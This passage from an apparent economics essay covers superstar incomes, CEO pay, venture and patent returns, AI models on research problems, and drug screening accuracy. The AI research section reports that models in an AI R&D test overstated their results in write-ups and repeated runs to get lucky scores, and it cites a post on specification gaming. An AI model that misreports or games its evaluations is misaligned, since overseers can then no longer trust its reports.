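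Recovery then becomes as important as avoiding the first mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by a mistake, or failed. Suppose each step has a 3 percent chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5 percent chance of turning a contaminated run into a failure. If the agent never corrects itself, about 11 percent of runs last 100 steps without failing. Halving the rate of mistakes raises that to 31 percent. Keeping the original rate but giving the agent a 10 percent chance per step of repairing a contaminated run raises it to 44 percent, and a 50 percent chance raises it to 77 percent.

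In the 2,518 recorded runs that the same review describes, today's agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. They do better when they get an error message. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated world where agents have to find food and build things, most eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected building site, but lost track of details over long stretches without error messages. Real work often provides no such messages. In 84.1 percent of the failed runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the last step looked correct on its own. A worker who inspects only the end of a chain, as in the model from Demirer and colleagues, could miss many of these failures unless the check covers the whole result.

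### What the buyer of a long chain wants

A company that hires an agent to move its payroll records to new software wants one that rarely makes mistakes, notices when it has made one, and reports any it can't fix. Once every record matches, the company gains nothing from further work. An agent that always seeks a higher score might carry on and tidy the database. If the job takes 100 steps and the agent is 99.9 percent reliable on each, adding 100 steps that could each damage the records lowers the chance of a flawless job from 90 percent to 82 percent. Extra steps help here only if they catch more mistakes than they cause.

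How much reliability is worth paying for depends on the stakes. On a job worth $1 million, raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent is worth $9,000, and raising it to 99.99 percent is worth another $900. If failure also does damage, as in the Challenger disaster, each gain is worth more, but each further gain is still worth about a tenth of the one before. At some point another round of checking costs more than it saves. A satisficing agent with a demanding threshold, such as passing every test and reconciling every record, can stop at that point.

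A designer could still build a maximizer for this work by rewarding the agent for its probability of success. Such an agent would always have some reason to check its work again, but the buyer would gain almost nothing from the last checks. The buyer would usually gain more by spending money to find out where the agent fails. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that a system with a good average score can fail on the tasks a company uses it for most, so the company may need to test the agent on a mix of tasks that matches the company's work before deciding which steps to improve and which to check.

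## Markets where the best take most of the income

A comedy show can always be funnier, whereas a payroll job is finished once every record matches. A recording also lets millions of people watch the same show. In his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*, Sherwin Rosen asked why the top performers in markets like comedy earn so much more than others who are almost as good.

### Rosen's model

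Rosen's explanation starts with the audience's time. A dull show takes up as much of an evening as a good one, so two mediocre shows are a poor substitute for one good one. Champarnaud (2011), in *Prices for superstars can flatten out*, sets out the algebra. A buyer who sees n shows of quality z gets n × z units of enjoyment. Each show costs the ticket price p(z) plus s, the value of the buyer's time. If all buyers are alike, every performer who sells tickets must offer the same full cost per unit of quality, v, because otherwise everyone would go to the cheapest. So

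(p(z) + s)/z = v, or p(z) = vz − s.

If an evening is worth $20 and v is $10, a performer of quality 4 can charge $20 and one of quality 5 can charge $30, so a show that is 25 percent better sells for 50 percent more. A performer of quality 2 can't charge anything.

The other part of the explanation is that one performance can serve many people. Suppose the mth seat costs m × 10 cents, and performers add seats until the next one would cost as much as a ticket. Then a new technology, such as broadcasting, cuts the cost of each seat by 90 percent, and the extra supply lowers v to $6.

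| Quality | Ticket price before | Audience before | Income before | Ticket price after | Audience after | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10 | 100 | $500 | none | 0 | $0 |
| 4 | $20 | 200 | $2,000 | $4 | 400 | $800 |
| 5 | $30 | 300 | $4,500 | $10 | 1,000 | $5,000 |

Before the change, ticket prices rise in a straight line with quality. Income after paying for the seats rises by $1,500 and then by $2,500, because better performers also sell more tickets. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that earnings are convex in Rosen's model because of this larger output, and that the model doesn't strictly need lesser talent to be a poor substitute. In the example, income would rise with the square of quality even if time cost nothing. After the change, the best performer earns more, the second-best loses more than half their income, and the third leaves the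 profession.

Cheap copying doesn't always enrich the star. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) gives an example based on work by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Two identical buyers would each pay up to $1 for performer A and up to $2 for performer B. If each performer can serve only one buyer, A earns $1 and B earns $2. If copies are free, B can serve both buyers, but A will cut prices almost to zero to win them back. B can then charge each buyer only the extra $1 they would pay for B over A, and so still earns $2 in total.

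When copies cost nothing to make, a star's income is the number of buyers times the star's lead over the runner-up. Even a small lead can earn a fortune in a large market, but a star with no lead earns nothing. Adler notes that if several performers were equally good, Rosen's model would still produce a single star, but competition would keep that star's income low.

Buyers also differ in how long they need to choose. A connoisseur can pick a baroque ensemble in minutes, while a newcomer may need an evening of reading. Rosen held that such differences could only bend the curve of price against quality further upward. Champarnaud argues that prices can instead level off at the top when the buyers of the best work are connoisseurs, who are too few to support high prices. Picasso, Dalí and Miró, for example, sold engravings to collectors quite cheaply for artists of their reputation.

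Champarnaud's argument seems to need another assumption. In Rosen's model, buyers choose how many shows to see, so they look for the lowest full cost per unit of quality. If the price curve flattens as quality rises, that cost is always lowest at the top or bottom of the quality range, and performers in the middle would have no customers. Prices can flatten if each buyer needs a fixed number of something, such as one lawyer for one divorce, but the best lawyers may still earn far more than the rest by taking more clients.

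### Talent or fame

In a rival account from 1985, Adler doubts that stars are more talented at all. Adler argues that people enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the artist's work. They learn by listening, talking to friends and reading the press, and the last two are easier if the artist is already popular. Among many equally talented singers, one may pick up a few more fans by chance. New listeners then prefer that singer, so the lead grows. An equally good singer can't win the audience over even by charging less.

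If Adler is right, income is convex in popularity, and a better performance may earn an unknown artist very little, so publicity would be the better investment.

The evidence Adler reviews doesn't settle whether talent or snowballing popularity explains stars' sales. William Hamlen measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that record sales rose with it, but that singers differed much more in voice than in sales. Rosen's theory predicts that sales should differ more than talent. But harmonic quality may have little to do with what makes a good rock singer. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox found that record sales follow the distribution a snowball process would produce, although buyers who choose on talent could produce it too.

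The Queen Elizabeth piano competition in Belgium provides better evidence. Its organizers draw lots for the order in which pianists play. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the order affects the results, and that pianists who place well have more successful careers. Since the draw has nothing to do with talent, some of the winners owe their careers partly to luck. That fits Adler's account, but it also fits a version of Rosen's in which concert promoters want the best pianist and use the ranking as their best guess of who that is.

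### What television did to entertainers

In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2021) tested Rosen's prediction about technology using the arrival of American television. Early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience than a theater could. A government plan based on fixed features such as population staggered the opening of stations across places. Koenig compared 722 local labor markets in the censuses from 1940 to 1970, covering actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers.

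Before television, about 4 percent of entertainers earned enough to be in the top 1 percent of all American workers. A local television station doubled that share to about 8 percent. The number of entertainers earning between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Jobs that paid between the 25th and 90th percentiles became scarcer. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent where people could receive a signal, though the estimated decline ranges from about 1 percent to more than 20 percent.

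Two events make it unlikely that television merely came to places where entertainers were about to prosper anyway. In 1948 regulators found an error in their model of how signals travel and stopped issuing licenses for four years. Top incomes did not rise in the towns that were next in line for a station. Then the videotape recorder, invented in 1956, let stations broadcast shows filmed elsewhere, and by 1970 having a local station no longer raised top incomes. Korla Pandit, an organist who had been popular on Los Angeles television, went back to giving piano lessons and playing at mall openings.

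These results are strong evidence that a larger reach concentrates income, but weaker evidence that the income goes to the more talented performers, because Koenig had no measure of talent. About 60 percent of the television stars Koenig could trace were already in the top tenth of earners in 1940, which could reflect either talent or fame. Television also gave neighbors the same shows to talk about, so Adler would have predicted much the same outcome.

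In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), Koenig said that superstars don't arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one.

### The best manager goes to the largest company

Chief executives can apply their talent on a larger scale by running a larger company, rather than by performing for millions of people. Suppose one candidate would raise the value of any company by 0.1 percent more than another would. That difference is worth $100 million to a company valued at $100 billion and $10 million to one valued at $10 billion, so the larger company will outbid the smaller one for the better manager. Economists call this an assignment model because it jointly determines who gets which job and what each job pays.

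Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, rank companies by size and managers by talent, so that manager n runs company n. When the effect of talent is proportional to company size, pay changes along the ranking according to

w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n),

where S is the company's value, T is talent and C is the effect of talent on value. The difference in pay between two neighbors in the ranking is thus their difference in talent multiplied by the size of the company at that point. As Autor (2026), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, explains, adding up these steps from the bottom means that each manager's pay depends on all the managers and companies ranked below.

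Economists can therefore estimate differences in talent from differences in pay. In 2003 the 250th-largest American company was worth about $25 billion. If the company doesn't hire a manager who would cost $25 million more than its own, hiring that manager must add less than 0.1 percent to the company's value. Gabaix and Landier's full estimate is much smaller. Replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best for a year would raise the company's value by 0.016 percent, or about $4 million, even though the best earns 530 percent more in their model.

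The 530 percent figure is calculated by assuming that company sizes follow an exact power law, which would make the largest company 250 times as large as the 250th. The largest company would then be worth over $6 trillion, far more than any company was worth in 2003, so the figure is best read as an illustration. The estimate of 0.016 percent is based mainly on actual pay and company value in the middle of the ranking.

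In the same calibration, talent has an upper limit, and pay is proportional to 1/√d, where d is a manager's distance from that limit. Each time d halves, pay rises by 41 percent. Pay is therefore sharply convex in talent, even though managers' talents are nearly equal.

*The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö 2008) used a similar model and also found that chief executives' pay differs mostly because their companies differ. Gabaix and Landier report an estimate from a 2003 draft of Terviö's work that if the top 1,000 chief executives had all been only as good as the lowest-ranked of them, their companies would have produced $25 billion to $37 billion less in 1999. The executives earned $5 billion, so shareholders kept most of the gain.

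These estimates assume that a manager's market price reflects talent, but Gabaix and Landier show that other companies' pay decisions can easily distort it. In their model, if 10 percent of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of the same size, the pay of every chief executive doubles, because the other companies must match the offers. The model also fits the period from 1980 to 2003, when pay and company values both rose about sixfold, better than the period from 1936 to 1970, when executive pay hardly changed.

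Unexpected deaths suggest that individual executives can change a company's value by much more than 0.016 percent. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied 449 deaths of chief executives between 1980 and 2012. In a tenth of cases the company's shares fell by at least 13 percent within four days, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11 percent. Some of this is ordinary share price movement, but the reactions also predicted later profits and failures. Both findings can hold if the important differences are in how well a manager suits a particular company. An assignment model with a single ranking of talent leaves out this fit, and a board that paid for the top-ranked manager could still hire someone who suits the company poorly.

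Incomes have also become more concentrated outside the boardroom. Autor presents figures from Jon Bakija, Adam Cole and Bradley Heim showing that the top 1 percent of American households received 9.7 percent of national income, including capital gains, in 1979 and 21.0 percent in 2005. Within that group, the share of national income going to people in finance rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percent, while the share going to people in medicine rose only from 1.2 to 1.8 percent. This fits Rosen's model, since a fund manager can handle ten times as much money but a surgeon can't operate on ten patients at once. Changes in taxes, regulation and share prices could also explain some of the difference.

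### What AI companies pay for researchers

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years, double its earlier offer. That same month, Bloomberg reported that Meta had hired the head of Apple's AI models team with a pay package worth more than $200 million.

Under the assignment model, these researchers could earn this much without being hundreds of times better than their colleagues. Computing power multiplies a researcher's work at an AI company. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $70 billion, much of it on data centers. A researcher whose ideas made that spending 0.1 percent more productive would be worth $70 million a year, more than the $62.5 million a year in the offer to Deitke. On this view, pay for top researchers should rise as companies build more data centers, even if the researchers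 get no better.

But the offers don't show that anyone is worth that much. A company that is behind may bid for a researcher partly to take them from a rival, as in a tournament where only the lead counts. The contagion in Gabaix and Landier's model could also apply here, because only a handful of companies are bidding, and one that pays double can raise the price for all of them.

### When the star is a model

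The best chief executive can run only one company, so the 250th-largest company has to settle for someone else. The developer of the best AI model can run many copies of it, so the 250th-largest company can rent it on the same day as the largest, unless the developer has too few chips to serve everyone.

Demand could therefore concentrate on one model more completely than it ever did on one singer. But the premium its developer can charge can't exceed the value of the model's lead, because a rival can cut its price until buyers are indifferent between the two, as in the example from Borghans and Groot. If the best model's work on a job is worth $100 and the next best model's is worth $95, the premium is at most $5. Over a million jobs, that is at most $5 million, and it disappears if the rival catches up.

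The best model's lead over cheaper ones is worth almost nothing on a simple tax return but could be worth millions to a company choosing drug candidates. Buyers should therefore pay for the best model mainly where extra performance keeps adding value, and use cheap models for other tasks.

Buyers of AI models pay large premiums, though not always for better performance. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Closed models, which only their developers or licensed partners can run, handled about 80 percent of the text even though they cost about six times as much on average as open models, which anyone can download. Open models usually matched the performance of the leading closed ones within months. Many users stayed with a closed model even when an open one was cheaper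 and better on standard tests.

Some of those users may have cared about qualities that the tests don't measure, such as security or reliability on long jobs. Others may have chosen what they knew or what their colleagues used, as Adler's music fans do. The 80 percent also covers closed models of every price, so we can't infer from it how many buyers insist on the single best one.

Buyers who pay for the best model may still want it to stop when the task is done. A law firm, for example, may choose the most capable model available to check a contract and want it to finish once it has checked every clause.

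## Skewed returns in venture capital, patents and frontier research

An investor has to put money into a startup before anyone knows whether it will succeed. In 1999 two venture capital firms, Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins, each invested $12.5 million in Google, a new search engine in a crowded market. Other investors turned Google down. When Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, the stake was worth more than $4 billion, or 320 times what it had cost. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, use the story to argue that most venture capital investments fail and that even professionals can't tell in advance which ones will succeed.

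### How few investments pay for the rest

Kerr and colleagues followed US startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss, while the 6 percent that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns. Many sale prices were missing, so the researchers guessed them, for example by assuming that an acquisition with no reported price fetched 1.5 times the investors' cost. Other plausible guesses gave similar results.

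Investors' rules of thumb understate how uneven venture returns are. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, quotes the investor Fred Wilson, who expected to lose everything on a third of his investments, roughly break even on another third and make most of his returns on the rest.

### Buying information in stages

If most startups fail, it makes sense to find out cheaply which ones deserve more money. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. Otherwise it is worth nothing, so it loses $10 on average. If one project in ten passes an early test that never rejects a project that would have worked, each project that passes has a 10 percent chance of success. Funding it is then worth $890 on average, after subtracting the $110. Because only one project in ten passes, the test is worth up to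 $89 per project tested.

At $20 a test, an investor with 100 such projects would spend $2,000 on tests and $1,100 on the ten that pass, and could expect one success worth $10,000. Funding all 100 without testing would cost $11,000 for the same success. A startup's first round of funding works like the test. It gives investors an option, which is the right to invest more if the news is good and walk away if it isn't.

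A more accurate test adds little here, because it only reduces how often the investor wastes $110. A test that passed only five projects in a hundred, still without missing a winner, would be worth $94.50 per project, and a perfect one $98.90. Better judgment is worth most to an investor who has plenty of projects to test but too little money to fund them. If the investor can fund only ten in full, doubling the success rate among funded projects from 10 to 20 percent raises the expected profit, before the cost of tests, from $8,900 to $18,900.

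The cost of early tests also affects which technologies get funded. A software company can test a product for little money, while a new way of producing renewable energy may need a large plant before anyone knows whether it works. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* that when experiments became cheaper, investors gave a little money to more startups and became more willing to abandon them. As a result, complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less, made up a smaller share of innovation.

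### Patents and the shape of the tail

Returns from patents are even more skewed than returns from startups. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) compared several datasets in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*. The tail exponents in the table come from the most valuable part of each sample, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

| Sample | Period | Number | Share of value in the top tenth | Tail exponent |
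|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | Filed in 1977 | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents on US inventions | Filed in 1977 | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard's licensed patents | Royalties, 1977–1995 | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities' licensed patents | Royalties, 1991–1994 | 350–466 a year | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Startups, Venture Economics data | 1969–1988 | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Startups, Horsley Keogh data | 1969–1988 | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
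| Newly listed technology companies | Listed 1983–1986, valued in 1995 | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |

The samples filed in 1977 include only patents whose owners kept paying renewal fees until 1995, so the skew is among patents that their owners thought worth keeping. Older estimates by Ariel Pakes also cover patents that lapsed. According to *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements*, Pakes found that the top tenth of patents accounted for 69 percent of the value in France, 56 percent in the UK and 47 percent in Germany. Those estimates rely on renewals, which show that a patent is worth more than its fee but not how much more, so they give little information about the most valuable patents.

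In 2017 Kogan, Papanikolaou, Seru and Stoffman introduced another way to value patents, based on how a company's share price moves when it receives one. In *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues show that this method tends to undervalue the best patents and overvalue the worst. It therefore probably makes patent values look less skewed than they are.

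Researchers also disagree about whether such data follow a power law or a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve. Scherer and colleagues found that the lognormal usually fits better. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, but their full samples bend downward. The most valuable cases alone often look nearly straight, so a power law remains a reasonable description of them.

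The choice between a power law and a lognormal distribution matters a great deal for spending. Suppose an investor goes from 100 investments to 10,000. If a power law with an exponent of 0.9 held all the way up, the typical best result would become about 170 times as large for a hundredfold increase in spending, so the payoff from more tries would be convex. Under a lognormal distribution in which the top tenth of investments holds 60 percent of the value, the typical best result would become only about 8 times as large.

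Most of these samples have exponents below 1, but that can't settle the question, because a lognormal distribution has no single exponent. Its tail gets thinner further out. In the one just described, the exponent is about 0.8 at the threshold for the top quarter, 1.1 for the top tenth and 1.7 for the top hundredth. An exponent measured over a broad group of successes may therefore exaggerate how common the largest ones are. The convex case also can't continue forever, because any company's worth is limited.

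Even so, returns are skewed enough to make averages unreliable. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that a large portfolio still carries substantial risk and that governments shouldn't judge a technology program harshly for having many failures.

### Skill and luck

Extreme returns give investors a reason to pay for better judgment only if it can help them pick the winners. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns, measured on a logarithmic scale, was only 0.1. The correlation was even lower for a group of angel investors, who put their own money into young companies.

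These figures don't show that the investors lacked skill, because they cover only funded companies and leave out whatever skill went into rejecting the others. Even a weak signal can be valuable when returns are so uneven. If returns follow the lognormal distribution above, a company that scores one standard deviation higher has an expected return about 17 percent higher. With a correlation of 0.2, the difference would be 36 percent.

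An impressive record can easily be luck. Suppose each of the 462 venture firms active in the US in 2010 made 20 investments, each with the same 6 percent chance of returning more than five times its cost. By chance alone, about 134 firms would have no such winner, while about 13 would have four or more and look brilliant.

One test is whether such firms do better than the rest on their next 20 investments, but even lasting success could have started with luck. Founders with several offers may prefer an investor who backed a famous company, so one lucky investment can bring in better startups later. The firm's high returns would then come from its access to better companies, and another investor couldn't match them by copying its analysis.

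Scherer and colleagues looked for the role of luck in how technology companies performed after going public. They imagined investing $1,000 in each of 110 companies that listed between 1983 and 1986. By 1995 the stake in Adobe was worth $77,565, yet the whole portfolio had barely beaten the NASDAQ index. The companies' values became more uneven over time, and monthly price changes were close to random. Compounding random gains and losses produces a lognormal distribution of values, even if the companies start out equal.

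This evidence is weaker than it looks, because share prices can move randomly even when managers differ greatly in skill. Once investors recognize a good manager, the share price already reflects what they expect that manager to achieve, and only surprises move it.

Chance can't easily explain all of the skew, either. In older data on corporate research projects, 57 percent succeeded technically, 65 percent of those reached the market, and 74 percent of those earned an adequate return, so 27 percent did all three. Scherer and colleagues simulated companies with similar odds but equal potential profits. The top tenth earned only 24 percent of the total, far less than in any of the real samples. Some projects must have had much higher potential profits from the start. A researcher who can recognize those projects may therefore earn more than one who is only better at completing whatever project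 comes along.

### Growth from the best recipe

The best ideas can also benefit people who never invested in them. Once someone discovers a better way to make steel, other producers can eventually adopt it, but a method worse than the current one adds nothing. Economists can therefore model growth as a search in which only the best idea so far counts.

In a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum, researchers draw ideas from a probability distribution, which must have a Pareto tail for growth to be steady. Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that a thin tail is enough if ideas are combinations of existing ingredients. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, because it can be added to or left out of every existing one, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes.

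Suppose the chance that a recipe's value exceeds x is e^(−x), which is a thin tail. The expected best of K recipes is then about

ln K + 0.58.

With N ingredients there are K = 2^N recipes, and the expected value of the best one is about 0.69N + 0.58. That is about 7.5 for 10 ingredients (1,024 recipes), 14.4 for 20 (about a million recipes) and 28.3 for 40. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, the value of the best recipe eventually grows at the same rate.

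The payoff rises linearly with the number of ingredients but is strongly concave in the number of recipes tried, since each doubling of recipes adds the same 0.69. Trying a million recipes instead of a thousand takes a thousand times as many trials and doesn't quite double the result. The model also assumes that someone evaluates every combination, and 40 ingredients allow more than a trillion. A researcher who could tell which recipes to skip would therefore be extremely valuable, even though no single recipe is far better than the rest.

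### What the second team keeps

Scientists compete to publish a discovery first, and many believe that the winner takes nearly all the credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested this belief in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database, which keeps it secret until around the time of publication. Hill and Stein used the database to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had finished the same project without knowing about each other.

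The losing team's papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner's. The loser thus received about 44 percent of the pair's total, whereas in a winner-take-all race it would have received none. Most of the gap arose because the losing papers appeared in less prestigious journals. The split also depended on reputation, with a well-known lab receiving 65 percent of the citations when it beat an obscure one, but an obscure lab receiving only 46 percent when it beat a well-known one.

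Being scooped can also hurt a scientist's career. Scooped scientists received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 percent fewer. The study probably understates the harm of losing earlier in the race, because a team that gives up before uploading anything leaves no record of its project.

Scientists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the harm it does. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent expected a 27 percent chance of being scooped between submission and publication, and a 59 percent loss of citations if it happened, for an expected loss of 16 percent. The actual figures are 3 percent and 21 percent, for an expected loss of 0.6 percent. This fear affects the research itself. Hill and Stein found that scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their results two months sooner and did significantly lower-quality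 work (Kellogg Insight, 2025).

### AI on open problems

Mathematics may be closer to winner-take-all than structural biology, where a second protein structure can be useful because it confirms the first. A proof that a computer has checked needs no confirmation. In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An almost complete proof might have contained useful ideas, but it would not have settled the question.

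The payoff from proving a famous conjecture is therefore close to all-or-nothing, and the threshold is extremely high. A slightly weaker model may earn almost nothing, which gives buyers a strong reason to want the best one. But they don't need a model that keeps going forever, because an agent that stops as soon as Lean accepts its proof has already earned most of the reward. Some further work is still worthwhile, such as shortening the proof. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, and a later one had 76,000.

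It is harder to say how much human skill the proof required. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes an account in which Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. It also cautions that simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model and checking its answers. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof, describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

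AI did much worse at inventing a better way to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialized chips. The models had to match a recent training method invented by humans, which they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, or 15 percent after adjusting for slower training. According to the full report (Owen, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

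Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely, and they overstated the results in their write-ups. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still didn't fully match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

A training method that achieves 15 percent of the human method's gain may be worth nothing to a company choosing only one, because the company would use the human method unless it could combine the two. A method that beat the human one could pay off on every later training run. If a company spends $10 billion a year on training, a method that does the same work for 1 percent less saves $100 million, and one that does it for 2 percent less saves $200 million. These savings grow in proportion to the improvement over the best existing method, although a lead over rivals could make the improvement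 worth more.

A new idea can also be worth much more than small adjustments. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes attempts to train an image-recognition program as quickly as possible. Two models improved on their starting point by about 23 percent, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both considered training on smaller images at first but didn't try it, while Fable did and broke the record.

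Much research lacks the clear score that task had. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Agents may overcome this weakness soon. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure, so a company may struggle to tell whether a more expensive model is the better researcher.

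## Drug discovery: rare winners and the accuracy of tests

Drug companies can rank thousands of candidate molecules within months by testing them on cells and animals. But only trials in people show which ones work, and those take years and usually fail. A company's earnings therefore depend heavily on how well its early tests predict trial results.

### From target to approval

A typical project begins with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists screen large collections of compounds for ones that act on the target, adjust the most promising, and test them in cells and animals. The best few go on to trials in people. The table follows 1,000 drugs that reach the first trial, using success rates for 2014 to 2023 from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

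| Stage | Main question | Success rate | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe in a small group of people? | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | Do large trials confirm that it works? | 55% | 72 |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits justify approval? | 92% | 67 |

The odds range from 19.1 percent for blood disorders to 4.5 percent for respiratory ones, according to the longer version of the same analysis, Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* Most of the cost of a new drug comes from failed candidates. The average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch was $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010, according to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*.

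Nearly all the drugs that fail in people had looked good in tests on cells and animals. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six decades of studies and found that 77 percent of failures had biological causes, such as toxicity or lack of effect. Several of the researchers work for groups that oppose animal testing or for companies that sell alternatives, so their case against animal tests deserves some caution. But the failure rates they report, 80 to 91 percent since the 1960s, are close to the industry's own figures.

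### A few drugs pay for the rest

Among the drugs that reach the market, a few earn much of the money. The economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon studied drugs introduced in the US from the 1970s to the 1990s and found that the top tenth earned about half of the total returns. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* found that, of 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011, about half never made a list of the 3,000 best sellers in their first ten years.

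The skew is now extreme because of GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Eli Lilly sells one such molecule, tirzepatide, as Mounjaro for diabetes and as Zepbound for weight loss. In the third quarter of 2025, Mounjaro brought in $6.5 billion and Zepbound $3.6 billion, according to Close Concerns, a company that follows the diabetes industry. Tirzepatide therefore earned 57 percent of Lilly's total revenue, which was $17.6 billion according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2025 financial results, highlights R&D pipeline momentum* (2025). A year later, quarterly revenue had grown to $24.4 billion, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026). Mounjaro alone brought in $10.7 billion of that, according to *礼来第三季度营收243.97亿美元超预期，上调全年营收指引* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

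Deloitte estimates that the largest drug companies can expect a return of 7.0 percent a year on their late-stage research, but only 2.9 percent if GLP-1 drugs are left out.

Competition from older drugs helps explain why payoffs are so uneven. Many good treatments are now cheap generics, so doctors have little reason to prescribe a new drug that is only about as good, and it earns little. If a new drug is clearly better, its sales can climb quickly as patients switch. Developing a mediocre drug can cost as much as developing a great one, so profits are even more uneven than sales.

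### Eroom's law

From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, research spending per new drug rose about 100-fold over the sixty years. The drug industry analyst Jack Scannell named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

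Over the same period, the tools improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. The cost of screening a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet drugs are more likely to fail in trials than they were in the 1970s.

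In Lubroth's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010. He still thinks his original explanations for the earlier decline are broadly right: competition from generics, more cautious regulators, companies' habit of responding to problems by spending more, and too much faith in brute-force screening. In his work with Bosley, he tries to show why screening more compounds helped so little.

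### Accuracy against numbers

In their model, each candidate has a true value R, which is how useful it would be in people, and a test score Y. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. The test ranks candidates perfectly when ρ is 1 and at random when ρ is 0. Candidates that score y standard deviations above average on the test have true values that average only ρy standard deviations above the mean. For example, when ρ is 0.4, candidates with a score of 4 have an average true value of 1.6.

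The company advances every candidate that scores at least y. A candidate is a winner if its true value is at least r. The chance that an advanced candidate is a winner is then

P(R ≥ r | Y ≥ y) = P(R ≥ r and Y ≥ y) / P(Y ≥ y).

Screening more candidates lets the company set a higher bar. The bar is 3.09 standard deviations above average if the company advances one candidate in 1,000, and 3.72 if it advances one in 10,000.

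Suppose one candidate in 100 is a winner. The table gives the chance that an advanced candidate is one of them.

| Predictive validity (ρ) | 1,000 screened for each one advanced | 10,000 screened | 100,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 8.5% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

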